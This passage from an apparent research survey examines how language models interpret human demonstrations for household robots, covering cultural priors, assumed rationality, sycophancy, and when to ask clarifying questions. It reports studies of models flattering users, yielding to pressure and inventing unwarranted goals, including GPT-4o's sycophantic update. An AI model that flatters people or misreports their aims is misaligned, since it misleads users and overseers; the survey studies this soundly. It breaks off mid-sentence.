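The obvious correction is to tell the interpreter where the person comes from. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this, using 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 combinations of language and country. The table shows how far each prompt moved a model's answers towards those of the matching survey respondents, compared with its answers to a plain English prompt. Negative numbers mean the answers moved away.

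| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question in the local language | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from [country]" | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as if you are from [country]" | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| "How do you think someone from [country] would answer?" | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models, and the three prompts that named a country worked about equally well for the fourth. GPT-5.4 started at an average distance of 0.343 from the survey, and the best prompt closed about a fifth of that gap. No prompt could have closed it entirely, because the model gives one answer while the people in a country give many. Only mentioning the user's country in a system prompt is one of the weaker options, so a builder would do better to ask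 the interpreter what someone from that country would probably have meant by the demonstration.

The improvement came mostly from questions about religion, gender roles and attitudes to work. Questions about trust in institutions and democracy remained difficult. Answers improved most for countries that differ strongly from English-speaking ones, such as Jordan and Egypt, and least for Britain, Canada and the United States. For those three countries, Qwen's predictions were further from the survey results than the answers it gave when no country was named. Models seem to reproduce the broad contrasts that people often write about, but not the finer differences.

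Evidence is mixed on whether prompting a model in a country's language makes its answers better reflect that country. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that the language of a prompt can significantly steer models towards a country's opinions. In the study of everyday norms, prompts in local languages removed 22% to 69% of the shortfall in variation, depending on the model. But Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the difference between the two countries in either Arabic or English.

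Naming a country in the prompt can make a model's reasons worse even when it improves the answers. Wedgwood and colleagues cite Durmus and colleagues' finding that such prompts can produce stereotyped justifications. This matters more when a model interprets a demonstration than when it answers a survey, which records only the answer. The interpreter's whole output is a justification, and the robot will apply it in situations the person never demonstrated.

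Suppose 5% of all families go around the holy book out of respect, but 30% of families in a particular community do. Learning that the demonstrator belongs to that community should change the odds against respect being the reason from about 20 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1. That saves three demonstrations, but "keep liquids away from paper" is still the more likely reading. An interpreter that treats the religious reason as nearly certain because of the community label is stereotyping, and it is wrong about most families in the community.

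### Few studies involve robots or people's intentions

Nobody appears to have run the most relevant experiment, which would show a model the same behaviour by people from different cultures and compare its interpretations with what each person said they meant. The closest test is *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues, 2025), which contains 5,095 questions about what people in culturally varied photographs believe, feel or intend. The best model answered 93.88% correctly, but Al Nazi and colleagues warn that models may score well by choosing the most positive description without relying on the picture. On questions about false beliefs, accuracy ranged from 19% to 83%. *XToM* (2025) found that models' performance on questions about beliefs, desires and intentions also depends on the language of the question.

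Studies of robots have mostly tested what a robot should do rather than what a person meant. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) asked four models whom a robot should help first, such as a child or a grandparent. They ran nine scenarios in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico, and collected 57,600 decisions. The models matched the countries' known preferences nearly twice as well in English and Spanish as in Chinese and Japanese. Telling a model to reason could worsen the match, while prompts with contrasting examples from different cultures improved it most reliably. The preferences used for comparison came from a survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in a fatal crash, so they may not reflect what people want from a robot in a care home.

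A smaller study, *Exploring LLM-generated Culture-specific Affective Human-Robot Tactile Interaction* (2025), had a language model design ways for a robot and a Chinese or Belgian person to express emotions by touch. Participants were more likely to find a touch inappropriate if the model had designed it for the other culture.

Household robots may not change their behaviour even when somebody tells them what matters. In *RobotValues*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) generated 8,707 pictures of household situations, starting from descriptions of people in 64 countries, and asked ten models that can interpret images to choose what the robot should do. By default, the models favoured safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. The researchers then told each model which value to put first. The models picked a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time when that value matched their default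 choice, and 13% to 25% of the time when it conflicted. Picking at random would have achieved about 20%.

The models failed partly because they could not identify which action served which value, but they mostly failed even when they could. Training one model on such cases raised its success on conflicting values from 18% to 78%. The ten models are small ones that suit robots, and larger models may follow such instructions better. Still, a correct interpretation is of little use if the model that plans the robot's actions follows its own default instead, so a builder should test that model with interpretations that contradict its default.

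### Models expect people to choose well

Text also gives models a flattering picture of how people make decisions. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, had models predict people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $10. A standard rule of rational choice is to take the gamble with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each payoff times its probability. The table compares the models' predictions with that rule and with what people chose, when the models reasoned step by step:

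| | Correlation with the highest expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| People | 0.48 | – |

GPT-4o predicted that people would follow the rule almost every time, but people often did not follow it. When the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had done.

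Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's correlation fell to 0.28 with the rule and to 0.48 with people's choices. Reasoning is therefore still useful in an interpreter, although it makes the model predict more rational behaviour.

Liu and colleagues then tested the reverse task, inferring a person's preferences from their choices. The models ranked 47 choices between sets of sweets by how strongly each one suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. For example, someone who takes one sweet of that kind over two others probably likes it more than someone who had no alternative. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with the ranking by human observers. In a version with electric shocks instead of sweets, the correlation was 0.87.

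The human observers also assumed that the person was choosing rationally, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with those of a rational model. The experiment measured whether the models agreed with the observers, but did not test whether the observers were right about the person. A builder's colleague who reviews an interpreter's readings is likely to find them sensible because the colleague makes the same assumption, so the demonstrator is a better judge of whether they are correct.

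Suppose a demonstrator clears two full cups from a table in two trips. Carrying both at once would save 20 seconds but raise the chance of a spill by 1 percentage point. If the person chose rationally, avoiding a spill must be worth at least 20 / 0.01 = 2,000 seconds to them, or about 33 minutes. But people often give small risks too much weight. If this person treats a 1% risk as if it were 5%, the same choice shows only that avoiding a spill is worth at least 400 seconds to them. A robot that learns the first figure may take much slower routes than the person would want when carrying drinks.

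IRL will not correct this error, because its usual models of people allow only for random mistakes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls these models "noisily rational". If the interpreter and IRL both infer that the demonstrator is terrified of spills, this may be only because both assume that making two trips was a sensible decision.

### Newer models and human choices

The models in those experiments date from 2024, and later studies have had more mixed results. Most of these studies examine models' own choices, which are only indirect evidence of what models predict people will do. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that models' decisions were largely consistent with maximising expected utility, a version of the expected-value rule that allows for attitudes to risk.

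Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave models classic psychology questions and found that more advanced models answered more like humans on preferences but more correctly on beliefs. On six questions about preferences, such as attitudes to gains and losses, Claude 2 gave the typical human answer once and the more advanced Claude 3 Opus gave it four times. On ten questions about beliefs, such as how to judge probabilities, Gemini 1.0 Pro gave two correct answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave ten. A model that judges probabilities this well may be less likely to recognize when a demonstrator has misjudged them, though the study did not test that.

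Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested 12 newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on choices between a standard and a premium product. The prompt described the purchase either as a treat or as something practical. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the prompt described the purchase as a treat, and people's choices shift in the same direction.

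According to the theory that Sun and colleagues tested, people do this because a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price. Only 26% of the combinations of model and description showed both changes, compared with 25% expected by chance, in an analysis that left out GPT-5.4 and Gemini. A model can therefore get the choice right while weighing price and quality differently from a person. This is another reason to take the weights in a reward from demonstrations.

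### When a default is good enough

Replacing the language model with an engineer who writes features by hand would not make the prior neutral, because the engineer will list what matters in familiar homes. With different engineers, though, the mistakes would vary more than when one popular model repeats the same mistake in every home that uses it. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) makes a similar point about shopping agents. Models tend to reproduce average patterns from their training data, and the leading ones learn from largely overlapping data, so switching to another supplier may not help much.

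A default can also be right for most users. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) compared models with Americans on 555 everyday scenarios and found that the models predicted the average American rating better than most individuals did. Starting odds of 20 to 1 are reasonable if 20 out of 21 demonstrators have the default reason. But the remaining person may be in the minority again on the next task, and would then have to correct the robot repeatedly.

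A builder can reduce this burden by having the system keep the less likely readings and weigh how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a detour around the book carries a penalty of 1, and carrying something over it carries a penalty of 50 if the family objects. At odds of 20 to 1 against an objection, the expected penalty for going straight over is 50/21, or about 2.4. The robot should therefore go around the book even before it has seen a dry plate, while it still considers the default far more likely. A system that keeps only the most likely reading cannot make this calculation.

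### Telling the interpreter about the person

Information about the demonstrator can be as useful as several demonstrations. If someone says "nothing should pass over this book", the odds on the real reason may change from 20 to 1 against to 20 to 1 in favour. Without that statement, the same change would take about nine demonstrations of moving a dry plate around the book. The statement is about one object and reveals fairly little about the family.

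Knowing a person's nationality, religion or disability helps describe the person more than it helps predict what they want. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) includes a test in which a cleaning robot guesses how clean its owner wants the house from details such as the owner's ethnicity or gender. The paper calls such guesses potentially discriminatory, because a person's identity does not cause their preferences about cleanliness. Needs also differ within a group. For example, some blind people arrange household objects very carefully, and a robot that moves things in unexpected ways could disrupt their lives.

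Labels may also fail to correct the model's default. Reusens and colleagues cite evidence that models do not consistently follow the descriptions they receive, especially when the preferences are uncommon. The people who most need this correction may therefore benefit least from describing themselves. A builder can check how much a label matters by changing it while keeping the recording the same.

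If the interpreter runs on another company's servers, the household also loses privacy, because each request sends a profile of it outside the home. For most tasks, the builder can instead store short statements about objects and habits, and let the family read and delete them. For example, "Carry nothing over the book on the dining table" is enough for the robot to clear the dishes properly without a record of the family's religion.

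## Sycophantic readings

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please or agree with the person it addresses. Suppose a demonstrator knocks over a cup while reaching for a book. A sycophantic model may call the knock deliberate because that makes the demonstrator look competent, or it may repeat the purpose the operator wrote into the prompt. If the demonstrator then reads the interpretation, the model may drop a sound reading because the demonstrator objects to it, or keep a bad one because the demonstrator likes it.

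Most measurements of sycophancy come from advice and question answering. Two studies asked models directly about people's motives or intentions, but neither involved demonstrations for a robot.

### Kind accounts of motives and skill

In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) used a story about a physician who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided. The physician either keeps quiet or reports the fraud to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper. When the physician reports it, all ten models attributed to the physician more concern for others, less self-interest and less desire to harm the colleague than people did.

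The gap was wider when people and the model were not given a list of motives. In a similar story about an insurance company, between 8.5% and 16.3% of people's answers named a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues, depending on the version of the story. Gemma 4 12B, a small open model, named such a motive in at most 1% of its answers. After the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, the model's figure rose to between 55% and 93%. So the model can attribute a bad motive, but it needs a stated reason, and a recording of someone moving objects rarely contains one.

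Wu and Shi also compared Gemma's ratings with its internal activity. The low ratings for self-interest and harm matched weak internal signals, while the ratings for duty and concern for others were higher than the internal signals. Asking an interpreter to be franker might therefore remove some of the extra praise, but it probably wouldn't make the interpreter more likely to identify selfish or harmful motives.

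This is a charitable default rather than flattery, because the physician never sees the ratings. It doesn't extend to everyone, since Gemma rated a physician who kept quiet lower than people did, even on the good motives.

*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found that, across 80 scenarios, fine-tuned models shared the human tendency to call harmful side effects more intentional than helpful ones. People rated harmful side effects 7.62 and helpful ones 4.47 on a scale from 0 to 10. The models mostly did not show this bias before fine-tuning. An interpreter with this bias might uncharitably call a spill deliberate because it is bad, though the classic scenarios involve side effects the person foresaw, not slips.

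When a demonstrator knocks a cup, a language model's reading can be too charitable in two opposite ways. It can treat the knock as an accident when the person didn't care about the cup, which excuses their motives, or as a deliberate move to get the cup out of the way when they slipped, which flatters their skill. Since models interpret people's actions as good choices, builders should watch especially for the second error.

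A model is more likely to flatter when it addresses the person whose conduct it is judging. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who left bags of rubbish on a branch in a park without bins. GPT-4o said the user was not at fault and called their "intention to clean up after yourselves" commendable. Across 3,027 requests for advice, eight models offered emotional validation in 76% of replies, against 22% for people, and accepted the user's framing in 90%, against 60%. In a separate set of disputes, the models excused the user 42% of the time on average when an online community had blamed them. These rates are for advice, so they show that the tendency is common but not how often a model would misread a demonstration.

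### Purposes suggested by the prompt

An operator usually describes the task before the interpreter sees any behaviour. Amin and colleagues present the demonstrations to GIFT's language model as behaviour the person prefers, and the reference trajectories as behaviour the person does not. If the person knocks a cup during a demonstration, the model receives the knock as preferred behaviour too. *Act with Intent* (2026) trains robots on intentions that a model infers from successful demonstrations only. Its stated limitations include having "no notion of an intent being wrong".

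Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked five AI assistants to analyse famous poems but named the wrong poet in the request. The assistants often repeated the error, even though they could identify the right poet when asked. A model interpreting a recording might likewise accept a description such as "an expert clearing a desk" even if the demonstrator was doing something else.

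Newer models also follow suggestions from users and other sources. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 families factual questions with a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently reliable source than when it came from the user. When the user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the source's more often than the user's. A task description may carry similar authority, and so could outweigh what the demonstrator says.

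Telling the models that only a private grader would see their answers made little difference, so hiding the reading from the demonstrator probably won't solve the problem. A builder should instead remove the suggested purpose from the prompt.

Personal details can also make a model more likely to agree with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 14 models endorsed claims they should have challenged. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate by 6.97 percentage points. Conversations involving a different person also raised it, while long analytical text lowered it slightly. This is another reason to give the interpreter short facts about objects and habits instead of a profile.

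### The knocked cup

Suppose the direct path to the book passes so close to the cup that the person knocks it over. Going around would have been 2 units longer, and each unit of length costs 1 point. Three readings lead to three rewards:

| Reading | Reward for knocking over a cup | Cup in the robot's path | Cup 2 extra units of travel away |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear the cup away, then take the book" | +3 | Knocks it over | Makes a detour to knock it over |
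| "Take the book; the cup doesn't matter" | 0 | Knocks it over | Leaves it alone |
| "Take the book; the knock was a slip" | −10 | Goes around | Leaves it alone |

The reading that presents the person as most competent produces the worst robot, if the knock was in fact a slip.

Suppose one prompt calls the demonstrator an expert and another calls them a beginner. To keep the arithmetic short, we consider only the last two readings. Before it is given the recording, the interpreter assigns a 90% probability that the person wants cups left standing. Someone who doesn't care would knock the cup over half the time. Someone who does care would knock it over only by accident, which the interpreter assumes happens in 1% of an expert's reaches and 20% of a beginner's.

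| | Expert | Beginner |
|---|---|---|
| Cares about the cup, and slipped | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18 |
| Doesn't care about the cup | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
| Probability that the person cares | 15% | 78% |
| Expected penalty for knocking it over | 1.5 | 7.8 |
| Robot's choice, if going around costs 2 | Knocks it over | Goes around |

Both columns use the same recording, but changing one word in the prompt reversed the robot's behaviour. That word is useful evidence if the operator knows how skilled the demonstrator is, but misleading if "expert" is a courtesy or a template default. Even real experts make mistakes. *R³* (2026) includes an expert-collected demonstration in which the robot was supposed to move a blue cube but accidentally pushed a blue moon. The task still succeeded, so keeping only successful demonstrations would not have removed the mistake.

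In the model used by Villin and colleagues, telling IRL to expect more random behaviour overall from a beginner doesn't change the robot's best route, because a wrong assumption about overall randomness only multiplies the whole reward by a constant. If the program assumes the person is twice as consistent as they are, it halves the weights on both the cup and length, so the trade-off between them stays the same. To protect the cup, the beginner label has to change how the system explains the knock.

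*Robots That Know What to Ask* does something similar by giving each feature its own level of rationality, so careless behaviour near the cup is only weak evidence that the person doesn't value it. If the system then asks the person to attend to the cup, it treats the new demonstration as more reliable evidence about the cup than the first. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) separates two causes of poor behaviour, the demonstrator's randomness and a mistaken idea of the reward.

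Underestimating a demonstrator's skill may be safer than overestimating it. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) found that wrong assumptions about expertise led to wrong estimates of preferences. In the small grid worlds of *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), slightly underestimating the demonstrator's rationality worked better than overestimating it, particularly with little data. In the cup case, wrongly assuming the demonstrator is a beginner loses 2 points to an unnecessary detour, whereas wrongly assuming an expert saves those 2 points but can lose 10 to a spill.

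### Why approval is weak evidence

A builder may show the demonstrator a reading and ask whether it is right. People's reactions to flattering advice suggest that the demonstrator's approval may be unreliable. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. Participants either read about a dispute or discussed one of their own with a model, and the model's answers either supported their side or did not. They rated the supportive answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted the supportive model more. Those who discussed their own dispute with the supportive model also rated themselves as 25% more in the right than those who discussed theirs with the unsupportive one.

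The same tendency may lead someone who knocked over a cup to approve "you cleared a path to the book" because it is a pleasant account of a clumsy moment. They may even come to believe it, although the experiments measured judgements of right and wrong, not people's memories of what they had intended.

OpenAI ran into the problem on a much larger scale when, on April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI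 had no specific test for sycophancy before launch, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Training an interpreter on demonstrators' approval risks the same result.

### How much of the cause is preference training

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people rate agreement highly, and developers train models to produce answers that people rate highly. Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of answers in which people had chosen the more helpful one. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of the choice, though no single property changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. They also tested the model that scored answers during Claude 2's training. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare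 correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

Recent work suggests that preference training is a smaller part of the cause of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the answers people preferred were only modestly more agreeable than the ones they rejected, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points in three datasets. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right. A model could still learn from such data that agreement is generally rewarded.

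Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, developers train a model to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. After that stage, the models had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. On the test of social sycophancy, for example, Tülu 3's score rose from 47.5% to 74.5% during supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 73.7% after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

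The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may differ. Still, a model's sycophancy doesn't come entirely from people's liking for agreement, so a builder can't assume that an interpreter is free of it just because nobody trained it on preferences.

### Telling a correction from capitulation

Deferring to people about their own aims is often right, because the demonstrator usually knows better than anyone what they wanted. A user's opinion doesn't change a fact such as which country grows the most rice, so the rate at which models yield on factual questions can't be used as an error rate for readings. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) illustrates how much people can contribute. A person who watched a robot fail could judge how large the miss was and when it happened, while a model given the same video and asked for the same kind of correction recovered nothing useful.

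The builder can tell a justified correction from capitulation by checking whether the person supplied new information and whether the revised reading still fits the recorded behaviour. Shapira and colleagues likewise judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is correct. This standard suits readings of a person's aims well, because nobody can check them against a known correct answer.

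Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured responses to pressure and to evidence separately. After a model answered a factual question, the user either suggested a wrong answer without support or supplied a note with relevant evidence. The table shows averages over four sets of questions:

| Model | Gave up a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrected it when the user stated the note's content as their own view |
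|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

All four models gave the same evidence less weight when the user presented it. An interpreter with this tendency would discount the demonstrator's explanation of their own aim, which is often the best evidence available.

Training a model to resist pressure can make it resist evidence too. On one set of questions, such training made Llama 3.1 yield 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also made the model correct its answers after a reference note 53.7 points less often. Shapira and colleagues found a similar link in newer models. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, and 27% when a credible source gave the answer. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Half of the suggested answers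 were right, so Opus 5 was also rejecting many good corrections. Telling a sycophantic interpreter to stand firm in every case would therefore be a poor remedy.

A demonstrator's "no" is some evidence against a reading, even without an explanation. Suppose a reading has an 80% chance of being right, and people reject right readings 10% of the time and wrong ones 80% of the time. After a "no", the chance that the reading is right falls to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.16), or one third. The "no" doesn't indicate which other reading is correct, so it is sensible for the interpreter to become less certain. If it immediately announces a confident new aim, it has capitulated. "Are you sure?" shouldn't change the interpreter's confidence if people ask it equally often about right and wrong readings. A repeated objection also adds little evidence, because someone who says "no" once will probably say it again.

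The recording matters more when the person offers a specific alternative. Suppose the interpreter considers a slip and a deliberate push equally likely, and the person says, "I pushed the cup aside on purpose." If people say this 80% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false, to save face, the statement favours a deliberate push by 8 to 1. Suppose also that people stop to pick up the cup 60% of the time after a slip, and 5% of the time after pushing it on purpose:

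| What the recording shows next | Odds of a deliberate push | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The person continues to the book | 8 × 0.95/0.40 = 19 to 1 | 95% |
| The person stops and picks up the cup | 8 × 0.05/0.60 = 0.67 to 1 | 40% |

The interpreter should accept the explanation in the first case and remain unsure in the second, although the person said exactly the same thing.

A statement that doesn't fit the recording can still be a valid instruction. A person might say, "I kept well clear of the cup," when the recording shows that they did not. Even so, the statement suggests that they want the robot to keep clear. The builder can add that wish to the reward as a new instruction without changing the account of the recording.

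## When to ask the person

When a robot is unsure what a demonstrator meant, it can act on its reading, ask the person, or decline to act. Asking can settle the uncertainty, but it takes up the person's time. The right choice depends on how likely the reading is to be wrong, how serious an error would be, and how much the person's answer would help.

### What a question is worth

Suppose the best reading has a probability of 0.8, an error costs 10 and a question costs 1. Acting at once has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2. If the answer would remove a share r of that risk, asking is worth it when

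(1 − p) × L × r > c

Here p is the probability that the reading is right, L is the loss from an error and c is the loss from asking the question. With these numbers, 2r must be greater than 1, so the answer has to remove more than half of the risk.

*CAPTURE* (2026) proves a similar rule for assistants that can ask a user to confirm something. The assistant should ask when its chance of error is greater than the chance that the user's answer is wrong plus the ratio of the question's burden to an error's harm. In the example, the assistant's chance of error is 0.2 and the ratio is 0.1, so the user has to be right more than 90% of the time. If there are only two possible readings and the user is right just 80% of the time, asking doesn't help even if it takes the user no effort, because an answer that contradicts the best reading would only make the two equally likely.

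Declining has a cost too. Suppose the robot leaves the mug where it is, and fetching it costs the person 1.5:

| Case | Act | Ask | Decline | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error costs 10, answers are 98% reliable | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | Ask |
| Error costs 10, answers are 92% reliable | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 | Decline |
| Error costs 3, answers are 98% reliable | 0.6 | 1.06 | 1.5 | Act |

The reading has the same probability in every row, so no single confidence threshold could make all three choices correctly.

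With several readings and several possible answers, the general rule uses the value of information:

value of a question = average value of the best action after each answer − value of the best action now

A question's value is an average over the possible answers, weighted by their probability. If every answer would lead to the same action, the question has no value. For example, a robot carrying a mug would go around a laptop whether the person meant "keep liquids away from electronics" or "avoid this laptop", so it has no reason to ask which one they meant until another device, such as a phone, appears.

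Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models estimate these quantities and ask only when a question was worth more than it cost. They compared this rule with asking a fixed number of questions and with asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. They tuned both alternatives separately for each task and cost. The rule still matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores on a mixture of animal guessing, where a right answer earned 1, and medical diagnosis, where it earned 10:

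| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (confidence threshold of 0.9) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (always five questions) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (confidence threshold of 0.5) |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (no questions) |

The best confidence threshold changed with the penalty for asking, which is the main argument against relying on a threshold. But in the last row the rule did worse than never asking, so the model must have overestimated the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues also limited the model to closed questions and gave each one the same penalty, although a demonstrator may find some questions much harder to answer than others.

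### Acting first and accepting a correction

If a robot packs modelling clay by mistake, the person can take it out of the bag and say so. Suppose this correction carries a penalty of 2. If the robot has a 20% chance of being wrong, acting without asking has an expected penalty of 0.4, which is less than the penalty for asking a question. The same reasoning doesn't apply to spilling coffee on a laptop, because a later correction can't undo the damage.

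In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues included such corrections in the calculation. They tested their method, REVOIR, on ambiguous questions from simulated users. In a comparison using a small Llama model, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total once users could correct its answers. In simulated cooking tasks without corrections, it satisfied 56% to 59% of a user's hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions.

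They also found that reasoning models asked very few questions when reasoning effort was set above low. The models seemed to use the extra effort to compose a better answer instead of considering whether to ask. A builder whose interpreter reasons at length should therefore add a separate step for deciding whether to ask the person.

REVOIR looks only one step ahead, so it undervalues answers that the robot can use again. Suppose a detour avoids all risk but carries a penalty of 0.3, while asking a question carries a penalty of 1. The detour is better for a single trip, but after four trips the detours add up to 1.2, which is more than the penalty for asking once.

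### Models that do not ask, and what changes when they do

In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested whether language models notice that a person has left out some of their goals. They generated 500 planning problems, 100 in each of five domains. In each problem, the simulated person had between two and six goals but had told the robot only some of them. For example, the person might want block 5 on block 1, block 3 on block 4 and block 2 in the robot's hand, but mention only the first.

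The person also had false beliefs about the starting situation. The model received the real situation, the person's version of it, the stated goals, and the plan the person expected the robot to follow. That plan would not work in the real situation, but it contained clues to the hidden goals, much as a demonstration does. The model had to list everything the person wanted.

None of the models wrote a question, partly because the prompt requested a final answer in a single reply. In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write questions first. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, had the true goals and answered in the person's place. Each original model then listed the goals again with those answers in its prompt.

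The table compares results with and without questions, using the same wording for the final request. An unwarranted goal is one the person did not have.

| Domain | Gemma: hidden goals found | Qwen: hidden goals found | Gemma: answers with unwarranted goals | Qwen: answers with unwarranted goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 33% → 66% | 44% → 47% | 19% → 38% | 25% → 38% |
| Childsnack | 49% → 55% | 52% → 48% | 19% → 39% | 12% → 51% |
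| Driverlog | 37% → 52% | 66% → 57% | 7% → 23% | 7% → 41% |
| Rovers | 48% → 60% | 75% → 70% | 22% → 44% | 5% → 34% |
| Satellite | 30% → 37% | 55% → 51% | 17% → 21% | 5% → 19% |

Asking helped Gemma find more hidden goals in every domain, but Qwen found fewer in four of the five. Both models added unwarranted goals to more of their answers when they asked. The share of answers that listed every goal and nothing else, averaged across the domains, rose from 18% to 24% for Gemma and fell from 29% to 24% for Qwen. Mistral completed most problems only in Blocks World, where it found 46% of the hidden goals after asking, up from 33%, but added unwarranted goals to 88% of its answers, up from 82%. Llama completed too few problems for a useful comparison.

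The simulated person was both more and less helpful than a real one. It often listed every goal, which left the model little to infer. At other times it gave false information, such as saying that the robot's list of goals was already complete. Sikes and Sreedharan did not measure how often it did this, so we cannot tell how much of Qwen's decline came from false answers. The models were also small and open, with 24 to 27 billion parameters in the main comparisons.

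Unwarranted goals matter as much to a builder as missing ones, because a robot that acts on an unwarranted goal does something nobody wanted. After the person answers a question, the builder should have the interpreter cite the part of the answer or recording that supports each goal, and remove any goal without support.

Newer models have a related weakness. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles and assigning staff. A simulated operator knew facts that were missing from the records. Many of the facts that changed the best plan were paired with another that sounded equally important but made no difference. In one task, vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline changed the best routes, but vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline did not.

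Three of the four models asked questions regularly, and before submitting a plan they learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins. The fourth hardly asked any. On a set of larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered. Most of the models planned well when they received every fact at the start, so their main difficulty was working out what to ask.

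Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. When the model proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of an ordinary simulated user's replies. People often just said that the plan was wrong. Results from simulated users, including REVOIR's, may therefore overstate how much an interpreter would learn from a real demonstrator.

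### Asking for another demonstration

A person can also answer by showing. *Robots That Know What to Ask* presents a method that chooses what to request from the variation between demonstrations. Suppose someone carries a mug across a table five times, always within 3 degrees of upright, but passes 12, 45, 28, 60 and 20 centimetres from the laptop. They clearly controlled the tilt. The distance may not matter to them, or they may have been too busy with the tilt to control it. The method works as follows:

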